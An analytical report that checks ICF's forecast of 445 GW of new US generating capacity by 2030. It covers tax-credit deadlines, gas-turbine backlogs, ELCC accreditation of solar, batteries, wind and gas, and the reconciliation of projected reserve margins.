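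A gain of 24 GW is very unlikely, because developers added only about 31 GW in the second half of 2025, judging by the first-half total of 22.3 GW in e-mc2.gr's *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot*. A gain of 6 GW is plausible. Battery developers alone plan to connect 6.0 GW in December, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW* (2026), although some of that will surely be delayed until January.

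Two rougher checks give similar answers. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) analyzes EIA's list of the 368 power plants that opened in the first half of 2026. Solar, batteries and fossil fuel plants added 22.4 GW, 14% more than solar, batteries and gas added in the same months of 2025. If additions from these sources grow by 14% over the whole year and developers complete all their planned wind, the 2026 total will be about 66 GW. If developers instead complete 83% of the 86 GW they planned, the same share as in 2025, they will add 71 GW.

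ICF's figure is therefore the best of the three. Its forecast of 76 GW for 2027 also looks reasonable, partly because most projects that miss 2026 will come online the next year. Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reported that in September developers planned to add 82.7 GW of renewables and storage over the following twelve months. Taking 83% of that and adding 6 GW of gas gives about 75 GW.

Projects normally fall behind schedule, but how far behind depends on policy. In early 2025, EIA expected developers to add 32.5 GW of solar that year, and they built 27.2 GW. PV Tech's *EIA* (2026) links much of the slowdown to uncertainty about federal policy, which matters more for the later years of ICF's forecast than for 2026.

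### Solar, batteries and wind after 2027

Solar, batteries and wind make up 359 GW of the 445 GW. ICF's figures imply an average of 35 GW of new solar a year, compared with a record of 30.8 GW in 2024. Batteries would average 24 GW a year, compared with a record of 15 GW in 2025. Wind would average 12 GW a year, which is less than in 2020 or 2021 but more than twice what developers added in 2025.

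The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, cut short two federal tax credits for these projects. The investment tax credit returns part of the cost of building a plant, and the production tax credit pays for each unit of electricity it generates. Rabobank's *The US scrambles to meet surging power demand by 2030* (2026) sets out the new deadlines. A project that started construction by 4 July 2026 keeps the older terms, which give it four calendar years to begin operating. A wind or solar project that started after that date must be operating by the end of 2027 to get either credit, but batteries whose construction starts later can still earn one.

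A solar farm that started construction in June 2026 has until the end of 2030 to open and still receive the credit, while one that started in August has about 17 months. S&P Global puts the usual development time for renewables at 18 to 36 months. Almost every wind or solar farm that opens with a credit from 2028 through 2030 must therefore have started construction by 4 July 2026, and developers can no longer add to that group.

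This helps ICF's forecast, because the last four-year window closes on the same day as the forecast period and gives developers a strong reason to finish by then. The deadline could bunch completions into 2029 and 2030, as year-end deadlines do now. But many projects may have started only to qualify. Clean Power Press (2026) described the July cutoff as a test of physical work, and a developer can begin physical work on a site without a buyer for the power or a place on the grid. A project with a signed agreement has even odds of finishing, and nothing in the tax rules raises those odds.

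Some wind and solar projects that missed the date can compete without the credit. Rabobank cites cost estimates by the investment bank Lazard of $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour for large solar farms and $48 to $107 for new combined-cycle gas plants. Growing exports of liquefied natural gas could widen the difference by raising fuel prices. But the comparison covers energy alone, and a buyer who needs power after sunset must also pay for batteries or gas. Rabobank expects solar and wind additions to slow after 2027, when ICF expects total additions to jump from 76 GW to about 100 GW a year.

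The law also denies credits to projects that rely too heavily on what it calls prohibited foreign entities, mainly companies under Chinese control. Limits on the share of materials from these entities apply to projects that start construction in 2026 or later, and tighten over time. Rabobank adds that owners must certify compliance every year for ten years and may have to repay the credit if they fail to do so. Many solar farms due in 2028 are exempt from the limits on materials because they started construction before 2026. Batteries take less time to build, so most of those due from 2028 through 2030 had not started construction when the limits took effect and must meet them.

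Tariffs also hit batteries hardest. Rabobank estimates that duties on Chinese batteries and components have raised the cost of storage projects by more than 60%. Duties on steel, aluminum and copper raise costs for every kind of plant. Owners of projects due in 2026 have probably already bought their equipment, but owners of projects due in 2029 have not, so they bear the risk of whatever tariffs apply by then.

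S&P's analysts have changed their view of how this affects battery costs. In May, S&P Global (2026) wrote that costs were still falling and that stand-alone batteries would be the cheapest source of firm capacity by 2030. By August, its analysts were describing a broad rise in construction costs for batteries, solar and wind.

Operators' reports to EIA neither confirm nor rule out ICF's forecast of 120 GW of batteries. Operators added 8.3 GW in the first half of 2026 and planned 14 GW for the second half, 26 GW for 2027 and 14 GW for 2028, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). If they complete all of it, developers would have to add another 58 GW by the end of 2030 to match ICF's forecast. The list for 2028 is surely incomplete, since developers can still propose a battery today and open it that year. Rabobank expects only about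 15 GW of storage a year through 2030, but developers added more than that in the twelve months to September, so its forecast already looks too low.

Federal permitting matters most for wind. The government has paused offshore projects, and wind and solar farms on federal land face longer environmental reviews. Projects on private land can still go ahead in states that support them. ICF's 62 GW of wind is all onshore, so the offshore pause hardly affects it. But the 11.8 GW planned for 2026 includes 1.5 GW offshore and 3.65 GW from SunZia, a single New Mexico project that developers cannot repeat every year. If onshore wind adds 10 GW in 2026, it must average 13 GW a year from 2027 through 2030. The industry has exceeded that level only in its best years, when it had full tax credits and easier permits. The wind figure is the least plausible of ICF's three renewable and storage figures.

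### Whether 77 GW of gas can arrive in time

Gas has almost the opposite problem. Many developers want to build, the federal government supports them, and the equipment isn't available.

ICF expects 77 GW of new gas plants on the public grid by the end of 2030. It has not published the yearly figures, but EIA's and S&P's counts of planned projects suggest about 7 GW in 2026. If 2027 is similar, the other 63 GW would have to come online from 2028 to 2030, at 21 GW a year. Gas turbines would then account for 14 GW of the 24 GW by which ICF expects total annual additions to rise in 2028.

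Customers ordered 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025, the most since 2000, and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). In recent years through 2023, orders had ranged from zero to 11 GW a year.

The difficulty is the long wait for turbines. S&P Global puts it at four years or more, and Rabobank says GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has reported waits of up to seven. With a four-year wait, a turbine ordered in mid-2025 arrives in mid-2029, and crews then have to install and test it. One ordered in mid-2026 arrives in mid-2030, which is probably too late. Plants due in 2028 need turbines ordered by about 2024, near the end of the lean years. So 21 GW in 2028 looks very unlikely, and most of the new gas capacity would have to open in 2029 and 2030.

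The orders also can't be compared directly with ICF's 77 GW. Some of the turbines will go to data centers' own plants, which ICF excludes, but a combined-cycle plant's steam turbine adds to the capacity of its gas turbines. Owners can also add capacity at existing plants. Enverus expects that, until the shortage of large turbines eases, faster interconnection will most benefit smaller machines, such as reciprocating engines, and upgrades to existing sites.

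Cost is the other obstacle. According to Rabobank, a 1 GW combined-cycle plant cost about $722 million in 2022 and costs $2.4 billion now, or $2,400 per kilowatt (kW). Rabobank says the price could reach $2,800 per kW by 2028. Scott Wilmot, an analyst at Enverus, estimates $2,000 to $3,000 per kW in Power Magazine's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*. At Wilmot's prices, 77 GW would cost between $154 billion and $231 billion. American power companies invested nearly $215 billion in everything they built last year, according to Deloitte's Tom Keefe in the same article, so the industry could afford the plants over five years.

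Wilmot argues that, at current costs, a new plant would not earn enough to satisfy its lenders unless capacity prices in PJM rise above their cap or a customer signs a long contract at a premium. Large technology companies can afford such contracts, and Amazon already backs new generation for a utility in northern Indiana. But the gas forecast then depends on the data center forecast, because if the data centers come late, so will the contracts that would have paid for the plants.

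S&P's forecasts for gas are slightly higher than ICF's. Its analysts expected more than 85 GW from 2026 through 2030 in the Power Magazine article and roughly 80 GW in August, out of more than 400 GW of all types. The agreement with ICF is only partly reassuring, because forecasters can all see the same turbine orders and could all be wrong about how quickly manufacturers will deliver.

S&P Global's *Natural Gas Gains Ground* (2026) went further in late August, forecasting 51 GW more combined-cycle capacity and 37 GW less battery storage by 2045 than S&P had expected one quarter earlier. Its analysts cite cheaper domestic gas, rising construction costs for renewables and batteries, and the declining reliability value of each extra battery, which the next section explains. Gas has risen from 3% of proposed capacity in 2024 to 14%, and the amount of gas capacity in the queues has nearly tripled.

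Newer evidence supports this. In one recent count by Interconnection.fyi, gas made up more than a third of the capacity that entered the queues, while renewables and storage made up about 89% of the capacity that left. In October, *Fossil fuel generation pipeline rebounds while new clean generation slows* (DiGangi, 2026) reported similar findings by the Environmental Defense Fund.

This shift toward gas will probably reduce capacity additions before 2030, even if it raises them later. A canceled battery project could have opened in 2028, but a developer who joins the queue for a gas turbine in 2026 will add no gas capacity before 2030. Gas's share of planned capacity can therefore rise even as the country builds less in total.

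The 77 GW total is sensitive to when gas additions increase. If the increase from 7 GW to 21 GW a year comes one year later, after 2028, the five-year total is 63 GW. If it doesn't come until 2030, the total is 49 GW.

### If additions stay at 76 GW a year

The table compares ICF's forecast with slower paths, all in nameplate capacity and before subtracting old plants that close.

| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total (GW) |
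|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICF's forecast, rounded | 68 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 444 |
| The jump to 100 GW comes a year late | 68 | 76 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 420 |
| Gas stays at 7 GW a year | 68 | 76 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 402 |
| Additions stay at the 2027 level | 68 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 372 |
| Additions stay at the latest twelve-month pace | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 310 |

If additions stay at 76 GW a year after 2027, the total by 2030 would be 372 GW, which is 73 GW (16%) less than the forecast of 445 GW. That would still be a high rate of building, since the US has never added 76 GW in a year, and the 53 GW it added in 2025 was the most since 2002.

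A total between 370 and 420 GW fits the evidence better than 445 GW. Additions in 2026 are close to ICF's forecast, and developers' plans support its figure for 2027. The increase ICF forecasts after 2027 depends on turbines arriving at the early end of their delivery times, onshore wind additions matching their best years, and batteries that nobody has yet proposed to EIA. Additions could still reach 100 GW in 2029 or 2030, when the turbines ordered in 2025 arrive and the last tax-credit windows close.

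Losing 73 GW would greatly affect reliability. ICF counts on an average of 43% of its new capacity at peak. At that rate, the missing plants would have supplied about 31 GW, more than the roughly 26 GW of spare capacity ICF finds nationwide today. The real loss could be well above or below 31 GW, depending on which plants go unbuilt, because a gigawatt of gas supplies far more at peak than a gigawatt of solar.

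## Converting nameplate capacity into capacity at peak

Converting ICF's 445 GW of nameplate capacity into its 191 GW at peak depends on how much of each technology's capacity planners accredit. Most large US grid operators calculate this from the technology's *effective load carrying capability* (ELCC), which is the extra demand a grid can serve with no loss of reliability once a new plant is running.

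### How the calculation works

Carden, Dombrowsky and Nathan (2025), in *Effective Load Carrying Capability Study*, did the calculation for ERCOT. They applied 44 years of weather, from 1980 to 2023, to the plants and demand that ERCOT expected in 2026. For each weather year they tried five levels of demand and 25 random sets of plant breakdowns. That makes 5,500 runs of 8,760 hours each, or about 48 million simulated hours for a single mix of plants. A plant's ELCC depends almost entirely on what it can deliver in or near the very few hours that have a shortage.

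The calculation then has three steps:

1. Adjust the simulated grid until it just meets the standard of 0.1 days of shortage a year.
2. Add the plants under test, which makes shortages rarer.
3. Raise demand until shortages are back at 0.1 days a year.

The demand added in the last step is the ELCC. If 1,000 MW of new solar lets the grid carry 70 MW more demand, the solar has an ELCC of 70 MW, or 7%. Carden and colleagues get the same kind of answer by holding demand fixed and removing "perfect capacity", an imaginary plant that never breaks down, until shortages return to the standard.

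PJM compares shortages directly. Its measure is *unserved energy*, the electricity that customers want and don't get. According to PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026), each technology's rating is a ratio:

*rating = cut in unserved energy from a small addition of the technology ÷ cut from the same amount of perfect capacity*

### Why capacity factors don't explain the 191 GW

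Capacity factors would give a total of about 135 GW, much lower than the 191 GW that Windtech International assumed was based on them. At the midpoints of ICF's ranges for yearly output, solar averages 23% of its nameplate capacity and combined-cycle gas 80%. Wind averages 39% in Carden and colleagues' Texas simulations. Batteries count as zero, and the total is this low even with the unexplained 9 GW counted in full.

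A capacity factor also changes little when the rest of the grid changes, but accreditation can fall sharply. ERCOT's planning reports from 2010 to 2024 credited solar with 74% to 100% of its nameplate capacity. Carden and colleagues put the value of additional solar on summer evenings in 2025 at 5.5% to 7.3%, though sunshine in Texas had not declined.

### Why solar loses value as more is built

The first solar farms on a grid help meet high demand because they produce power on hot afternoons, when people run air conditioners. Once there are many of them, the greatest risk of shortages moves to the hours around and after sunset. Planners track this shift using *net demand*, which is demand minus wind and solar output. ERCOT (2025) considers the peak in net demand a better guide to that risk than the peak in demand itself. For September 2026, ERCOT (2026) placed the greatest risk in the hour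 ending at 8 p.m., and for August in the hour ending at 10 p.m.

Adding more solar provides little extra capacity in those hours. Carden and colleagues simulated a Texas grid with 30 GW of wind and no batteries, and found that increasing solar from 20 to 25 GW added 413 MW of ELCC, while increasing it from 55 to 60 GW added 1 MW.

In winter, demand often peaks before sunrise or after dark, when solar panels produce no power. Extreme cold also raises demand far more than extreme heat does. In Carden and colleagues' 44 weather years, the worst winter peak was 24.7% above a normal winter's, compared with 3.8% for summer. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, sees risk spreading from summer into winter as solar grows, according to slides that Minnesota and Illinois filed with the Energy Department.

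The choice of hour can change solar's capacity value by a factor of eight. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees reliability on the US and Canadian grids. Its *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) estimates that PJM's solar farms supply 59% of their nameplate capacity at the hour of peak summer demand. PJM's newest rating for solar is 7% of nameplate, because most of the shortages in its simulations happen in winter.

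### Why a battery's value depends on how long it lasts

A 1 GW battery that runs for two hours and one that runs for eight have the same nameplate capacity, but only the eight-hour battery can help through a long evening. For summer evenings in Texas, Carden and colleagues rated one-hour batteries at 14% of nameplate capacity, two-hour batteries at 27%, four-hour batteries at 55% and five-hour batteries at 68%. Each extra hour adds about 14 percentage points, as you would expect if the risk of a shortage lasted about seven hours.

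ICF's published figures don't include durations for its 120 GW of batteries, which is a serious gap. In the 2025 Texas battery fleet that Carden and colleagues modeled, batteries that last one or two hours made up 97% of the capacity.

Batteries are especially likely to fall short during cold spells. Demand stays high through the night and broken plants stay out of service, so batteries may run down on the first evening and have no chance to recharge before the second day. In PJM's model, a generator that runs from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. can therefore reduce the next day's shortage by more than its own output, because it recharges the batteries, which another battery can't do. PJM expects winter risk to grow, and its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* shows the rating for four-hour storage falling from 59% in 2028/29 to 42% in 2030/31 and 19% in 2042/43. The figures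 after 2029/30 are indicative and don't bind PJM.

### Why solar and batteries can be worth more together

Suppose demand on the invented grid is 10 GW from 3 p.m. to 8 p.m. and never above 9 GW at other times. A battery that can deliver 1 GW for two hours holds 2 gigawatt-hours. If it spreads that energy over the five hours, it lowers the peak by 0.4 GW. A solar farm that delivers 1 GW until 6 p.m. and nothing afterward doesn't lower the peak at all, because demand is still 10 GW at 7 p.m.

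With both, the solar farm covers the first three hours and the battery covers the last two at full power. Together they cut the peak by 1 GW, compared with a total of 0.4 GW when each is counted separately.

RTO Insider's *MISO Renewable Study Predicts Later Peak, Narrower LOLE Risk* reports the same effect on a real grid, where more renewable power makes the daily risk sharper but shorter. Wind and solar can also add more ELCC together than they do separately. In Carden and colleagues' summer results for a grid with 20 GW of solar and 30 GW of wind, adding 40 GW of solar raises ELCC by 1.5 GW, and adding 30 GW of wind raises it by 4.1 GW. Adding both raises it by 6.5 GW, about 0.9 GW more than the sum of the separate gains.

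Solar and batteries complement each other if there is sunshine just before the hours of highest shortage risk, so the benefit is weak where those hours fall on winter mornings. Dominion Energy's *Are ELCCs of renewable plus storage competitive with fossil fuel generation?* notes that PJM has no class rating for the combination and that Dominion wouldn't expect it to rate higher than storage alone.

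### Why gas doesn't count in full

Gas plants can run at any hour when they are working, but extreme cold tends to stop many of them at once by freezing equipment or interrupting the fuel supply. If breakdowns were independent, a large fleet would almost always have enough working plants to cover the broken ones. Simultaneous failures during peak winter demand are much more likely to cause a shortage, so they lower gas plants' ELCC.

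Having fuel on site makes a large difference to a gas plant's rating. PJM rates simple gas turbines at 59% and turbines that can also burn oil at 76%. New York has a separate class for gas plants in the eastern part of the state whose owners haven't committed to firm fuel arrangements for the winter. That class is rated at 55% outside New York City, Long Island and the lower Hudson Valley.

### PJM's ratings beside New York's

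The PJM column comes from PJM's newest ratings, *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, which apply to the year starting in June 2029. The New York column covers the area where the 55% rating applies and comes from *Final Capacity Accreditation Factors for the 2026-2027 Capability Year* (2026) by NYISO, the state's grid operator.

| | PJM, 2029/30 | New York, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
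| Solar | 7% (panels that track the sun) | 14% |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 20% |
| Four-hour batteries | 57% | 85% |
| Eight-hour batteries | 69% | 96% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 75% | 100% with firm fuel, 55% without |

The gas figures aren't quite comparable, because PJM's ratings already account for breakdowns, while New York deducts for each plant's own breakdowns separately. A New York plant in the 100% class therefore ends up with less than 100%.

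New York's ratings also depend heavily on whether they include capacity from the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a new power line from Quebec to New York City. NYISO rates gas plants that lack firm fuel at 55% with that capacity and 85% without it, probably because the line helps mainly in summer, so more of the remaining risk falls in winter. Including the line also lowers solar's rating slightly and raises wind's, which fits that explanation.

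The share of wind capacity that counts at peak varies by season as well as by place. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) credits its wind farms with about 15% of nameplate capacity in summer and 26% in winter.

### Rebuilding the 191 GW

Applying PJM's ratings to ICF's mix requires some assumptions. Suppose that all the batteries last four hours, all the gas is combined-cycle, and the unexplained 9 GW counts in full. The total in gigawatts is then:

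*(177 × 7%) + (120 × 57%) + (77 × 75%) + (62 × 37%) + 9 = 170*

That is 21 GW below ICF's figure. If all the gas plants were simple turbines, it would be 158 GW. New York's ratings give 225 GW if every gas plant has firm fuel and 190 GW if none does.

The New York ratings without firm fuel give nearly the same total as ICF's, but so do other sets of ratings. The technology columns in the table show accredited gigawatts, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

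| Ratings | Solar | Batteries | Gas | Wind | Total, with the other 9 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2029/30 | 12 | 68 | 58 | 23 | 170 |
| New York, firm fuel | 25 | 101 | 77 | 13 | 225 |
| New York, no firm fuel | 25 | 101 | 42 | 13 | 190 |
| PJM, 2028/29, six-hour batteries | 18 | 82 | 60 | 21 | 189 |
| PJM, 2025/26 | 25 | 71 | 61 | 22 | 187 |
| Invented: solar 20%, batteries 60%, gas 85%, wind 15% | 35 | 72 | 65 | 9 | 191 |

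The last four rows all come within 4 GW of ICF's total of 191 GW, although batteries supply 71 GW in one and 101 GW in another. So nobody can infer ICF's assumptions from the total, and matching it doesn't confirm them.

ICF's total for capacity at peak can't be a simple count at the hour of peak summer demand. For summer 2026, NERC's averages across the US and Canada are 60% of nameplate capacity for solar, 90% for storage and 20% for wind. Applying those shares to ICF's mix, and counting gas and the other 9 GW in full, gives about 313 GW. ICF has evidently allowed for riskier hours than the summer peak.

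For its 2025 report, ICF started from the grid operators' ELCC values and adjusted them for the changes it expected, according to a chart note by Batra and colleagues. If ICF did the same in 2026, the 191 GW is a sum of capacity rated region by region, and no single region's table should reproduce it. The battery rating deserves the most scrutiny, because each change of ten percentage points in it moves the total by 12 GW, almost half of the spare capacity that ICF finds nationwide today.

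### The dispute over accreditation

Grid operators, plant owners and environmental groups disagree about how to set these ratings, and large sums depend on them because capacity markets pay for accredited capacity.

The most basic disagreement is over whether to use average or marginal ratings. An average rating for solar, for example, divides solar's total contribution by all the solar on the grid, while a marginal rating measures what the next solar farm would add. PJM uses marginal ratings, which Bresler (2024), then a PJM executive, called a "more accurate representation of reliability contribution" in *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results*.

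Critics object that marginal ratings give existing plants too little credit. Early solar farms made afternoon shortages unlikely, but their marginal rating falls as a result. Average ratings avoid this problem. Carden and colleagues note that on a grid that exactly meets its reliability standard, the average contributions add up to the whole requirement.

Their Texas study gives average values for summer afternoons and marginal values for summer evenings. Assuming four-hour batteries and an 11% breakdown rate for gas, ICF's mix provides 261 GW at peak using the average values and 162 GW using the marginal ones.

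Supporters of the marginal method reply that developers deciding what to build next should see the value of the next plant. Paying solar its average value would reward them for projects that add almost nothing. An operator can also measure its requirement on the same marginal basis, so that counting less capacity from existing plants doesn't create a false shortage.

That answer works for a market but less well for judging five years of building, because ICF's 177 GW of solar is far too large to count as the next plant. In the Texas simulation that adds 40 GW of solar to the first 20 GW, the first 5 GW of the addition is rated at 8%, the last 5 GW at almost nothing, and the addition as a whole at 3.7%. If nothing else on the grid changes, the right figure for a large buildout lies between the marginal ratings at the start and the end. ICF hasn't published which kind of rating it used.

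Energy Central's *MISO's new method for capacity accreditation benefits storage more than solar* reports that from 2028/29 MISO will replace average ratings with a method that gives heavy weight to the 65 riskiest hours of each season. Testimony in a filing by Public Citizen, a consumer group, compares the new method to the ones PJM and New York use. Solar has a lot of accredited capacity to lose, since 12.2 GW cleared MISO's summer 2026 auction, according to Utility Dive. Four environmental groups have complained that MISO's rules don't specify how it will simulate shortages, as reported in RTO Insider's *Environmental Nonprofits Argue MISO's New Capacity Accreditation Missing Key Detail*.

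Investors complain instead that ratings change too much from year to year. The ratings in the next table come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2025/2026 Base Residual Auction* and its 2026/2027 and 2028/2029 editions. The 2027/2028 figures come from Energy Central's *PJM's ELCC Class Ratings Show the Vital Role of Demand Response*. Demand response means customers cutting their use on request, usually for payment.

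| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2030/31, indicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, tracking | 14% | 11% | – | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Onshore wind | 35% | 41% | – | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Four-hour batteries | 59% | 50% | 58% | 59% | 57% | 42% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 79% | 74% | – | 78% | 75% | 73% |
| Simple gas turbines | 62% | 60% | – | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| Demand response | 76% | 69% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 84% |
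| ICF's mix at these ratings (GW) | 187 | 171 | – | 179 | 170 | 155 |

An owner of 1 GW of simple gas turbines loses 80 MW of accredited capacity between 2028/29 and 2029/30 because their rating falls, even if the plant stays the same. PJM (2025) reported that a higher rating for demand response raised the amount that cleared from 5,531 MW in one auction to 7,299 MW in another, although customers offered nearly the same amount in both.

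PJM defends changing its ratings by arguing that the days with the greatest risk of shortage change too. Wind, for example, performed well on 7 January 2014, during a severe cold spell, and worse the next day. As PJM adds wind farms, shortages become less likely on days like the first, so most of the remaining risk is on days like the second, and wind's rating eventually falls. Keeping the old rating would spare investors a surprise, but planners would be counting on power that wind wouldn't supply. The defense is weaker when a rating jumps because PJM changed its rules, as it did for demand response.

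The last column matters most for ICF's forecast because it covers the year that begins in June 2030. At those ratings the mix supplies 155 GW, 36 GW less than ICF expects. That is too pessimistic as a national estimate, because PJM's winters don't represent the whole country's and marginal ratings understate how much a buildout this large would supply at peak. But almost all of the drop from 170 GW comes from batteries, and their ratings could also fall in other regions that add a lot of storage. ICF's 191 GW is plausible, but it has more room to fall than to rise if most of the batteries last four hours or less.

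The treatment of gas in winter is the most contentious part. SPP uses ELCC for wind, solar and storage but rates conventional plants on their past performance. Opponents challenged the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's approval of these rules in the appeals court in Washington (Advanced Power Alliance v. FERC). The objection to using two methods is that a plant's own record doesn't show how likely it is to fail in the same storm as its neighbors. SPP (2025) describes its approach as data-driven, and rating plants individually does reward owners who prepare for the cold.

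In testimony opposing federal orders to keep uneconomic plants open, Goggin (2026) cited Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when wind and solar supplied roughly 20% to 27% of the electricity at peak hours in SPP and MISO. One storm is weak evidence for a capacity rating, though, because the next one may bring less wind.

Gas plant owners can argue that old failures exaggerate the danger because they have since prepared many plants for the cold. Carden and colleagues accepted a version of this argument. They modeled the extra breakdowns in the two worst recent winter storms, then cut them by 85% because ERCOT forecast that plants would perform better. The next severe freeze will test that assumption. For now, New York's approach seems the fairest because it gives the higher of its two ratings to plants whose owners secure firm fuel. For ICF's 77 GW of new gas, the difference between the two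 ratings is 35 GW.

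## Working out how much capacity is spare

Estimating spare capacity comes down to one subtraction:

*spare capacity = accredited capacity − reliability requirement*

ICF's national figures, 26 GW today and about 20 GW in 2030, are small differences between totals of very roughly 900 GW or more, so a modest error in one of the totals can change them a lot.

### From one shortage in ten years to a reserve margin

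Planners find how many gigawatts the one-in-ten-years standard requires by simulating the grid with different amounts of capacity. Here are made-up results for the invented grid with its 10 GW peak.

| Accredited capacity (GW) | Margin above the peak | Days with a shortage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 11.0 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 11.5 | 15% | 0.1 |
| 12.0 | 20% | 0.02 |

The 11.5 GW row just meets the standard of 0.1 days a year, which gives this grid its 15% margin. The grid needs a margin because the 10 GW peak is a midpoint forecast. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) explains that the real peak has a 50% chance of being higher than such a forecast.

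Shortages multiply quickly as the margin shrinks. In the table, a grid that is 1 GW short of its requirement has fifteen times as many shortages as the standard allows. A study can therefore report a large increase in shortages even when the missing capacity is a small part of the total.

Planners also disagree about what "one day in ten years" means. Under the usual reading, a single three-hour shortage uses up the allowance for the decade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) defines it as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is enough for eight three-hour shortages per decade. NERC puts an area in its highest risk category if shortages exceed 2.4 hours a year, and in a middle category if they exceed 0.1 hours.

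The resulting margins vary widely. For summer 2026, NERC lists targets of 8.1% in MISO, 15% in New York and most of the Southeast, 18.6% in PJM and 20.3% in California. Some of this variation comes from how capacity is counted. PJM's target applies to installed capacity, so it has to be higher than a target for capacity already marked down for breakdowns and weather.

### Reconciling ICF's 26 GW and 20 GW

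The table is a rough reconstruction of the national calculation from ICF's published, rounded figures. It does not show ICF's own working, and it assumes that "total capacity" in ICF's release means accredited capacity.

| Step | GW |
|---|---|
| Total capacity in 2026 (26 GW is 3% of it) | 867 |
| Requirement in 2026 (867 − 26) | 841 |
| Requirement in 2030, with a 14% higher peak | 959 |
| Capacity in 2030 (867 + 191 from new plants) | 1,058 |
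| Spare capacity in 2030 (1,058 − 959) | 99 |
| ICF's forecast of spare capacity in 2030 | 20 |
| Difference to explain | 79 |

So the new plants should leave the country with far more spare capacity than ICF expects. Several things could account for the missing 79 GW.

Rounding is one of them, because ICF's "roughly 3%" could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. At 3.5% the total would be 743 GW and the difference 97 GW, while at 2.5% they would be 1,040 GW and 55 GW. A total in the upper part of that range looks more likely. Wilson and colleagues put the 2025 peak at 829 GW, and a requirement of 841 GW would be only 1% above that. With a 15% margin, the requirement would be 953 GW, 26 GW would be 2.7% of the total, and the difference would shrink to about 64 GW. This check isn't conclusive, because the 829 GW figure is the sum of regional peaks that occur at different times. A requirement of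 841 GW could also be right if ICF rates existing plants very strictly and sets the requirement on the same basis.

The choice of dates probably matters more, because the 191 GW covers five years of building but the 14% covers only four years of growth. Plants that opened in early 2026 may already be in the 26 GW, and plants that open in late 2030 will miss that summer's peak. In 2025 developers finished about 42% of the year's capacity by the end of June. If that pattern holds, about 357 GW of the 445 GW will open between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2030. The other 88 GW would have counted for 38 GW at peak, so leaving it out explains about half of the difference.

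**Retirements could explain the rest.** After the adjustment for dates, 26 to 41 GW remains unexplained, depending on the rounding. NERC counts more than 105 GW of confirmed and announced closures over the next ten years, measured by what the plants can supply at peak. At an even pace, that would remove about 42 GW in four years. NERC's count includes Canada, but retirements on this scale could reconcile ICF's figures without unusual assumptions.

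*Lower ratings for existing plants* would have a similar effect. Each 1% cut in the capacity planners count on from these plants removes 9 or 10 GW. In MISO, the accredited capacity of gas, coal and other thermal plants fell by 8.8 GW in a year because of both lower ratings and closures. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports NERC's finding that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 TWh at coal plants and 19.1 TWh at gas plants. Together, these increases equal an average loss of 6.7 GW over the year.

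*Higher reserve requirements* would add to the need. PJM's target rises from 18.6% in 2026 to 26.3% in 2030, which is an extra 12 GW at its present peak of about 154 GW. SPP has also raised its summer requirement and added one for winter. But part of PJM's increase may reflect lower ratings for its plants, so counting both the higher target and the lower ratings in full would count some gigawatts twice.

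| Possible explanation | Effect on the 79 GW difference |
|---|---|
| Rounding of the 3% | Between 24 GW smaller and 18 GW larger |
| Counting from mid-2026 to mid-2030 | About 38 GW smaller |
| Retirements at the average pace of NERC's ten-year list | About 42 GW smaller |
| Lower ratings for existing plants | 9 or 10 GW smaller for each 1% |
| PJM's higher reserve target | About 12 GW smaller |

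Dates and retirements are the most likely main causes, but many combinations of causes add up to 79 GW, and it is impossible to tell which is right without ICF's unpublished assumptions.

Recent history supports the broader point that new plants raise total capacity by much less than their own capacity. By NERC's count, batteries, wind and solar added about 23 GW of peak capacity across North America between 2024 and 2025, while coal, gas and oil plants lost about 24 GW through closures and lower ratings. With more hydropower and some smaller changes, the continent's total rose by 4.4 GW.

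Spare capacity of 20 GW would be about 2% of the country's accredited capacity. If peak demand grew by 12% instead of 14%, and developers built the same amount, spare capacity would nearly double. If additions stayed at 76 GW a year after 2027, about 31 GW less would be available at peak, and the surplus would become a shortfall of 11 GW.

### Planned closures and federal emergency orders

Owners have confirmed plans to close nearly 92 GW (nameplate) of fossil and nuclear plants by 2035, according to NERC. They have announced the closure of another 65 GW but haven't started the formal process. MISO has the most, at about 35 GW. The Energy Department's 2025 study used an older list with 104 GW closing by 2030, including 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas.

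If all 104 GW closed by 2030, ICF's surplus would probably disappear. At the 75% rating PJM gives combined-cycle gas, those plants would supply 78 GW at peak, about twice the loss the reconstruction above allows. ICF therefore probably expects some of them to stay open. Owners have already begun to postpone closures because demand is growing, and NERC's ten-year total is about 10 GW lower than a year earlier. Utility Dive reported that ICF's analysts list delayed retirements among the ways to manage the next few years.

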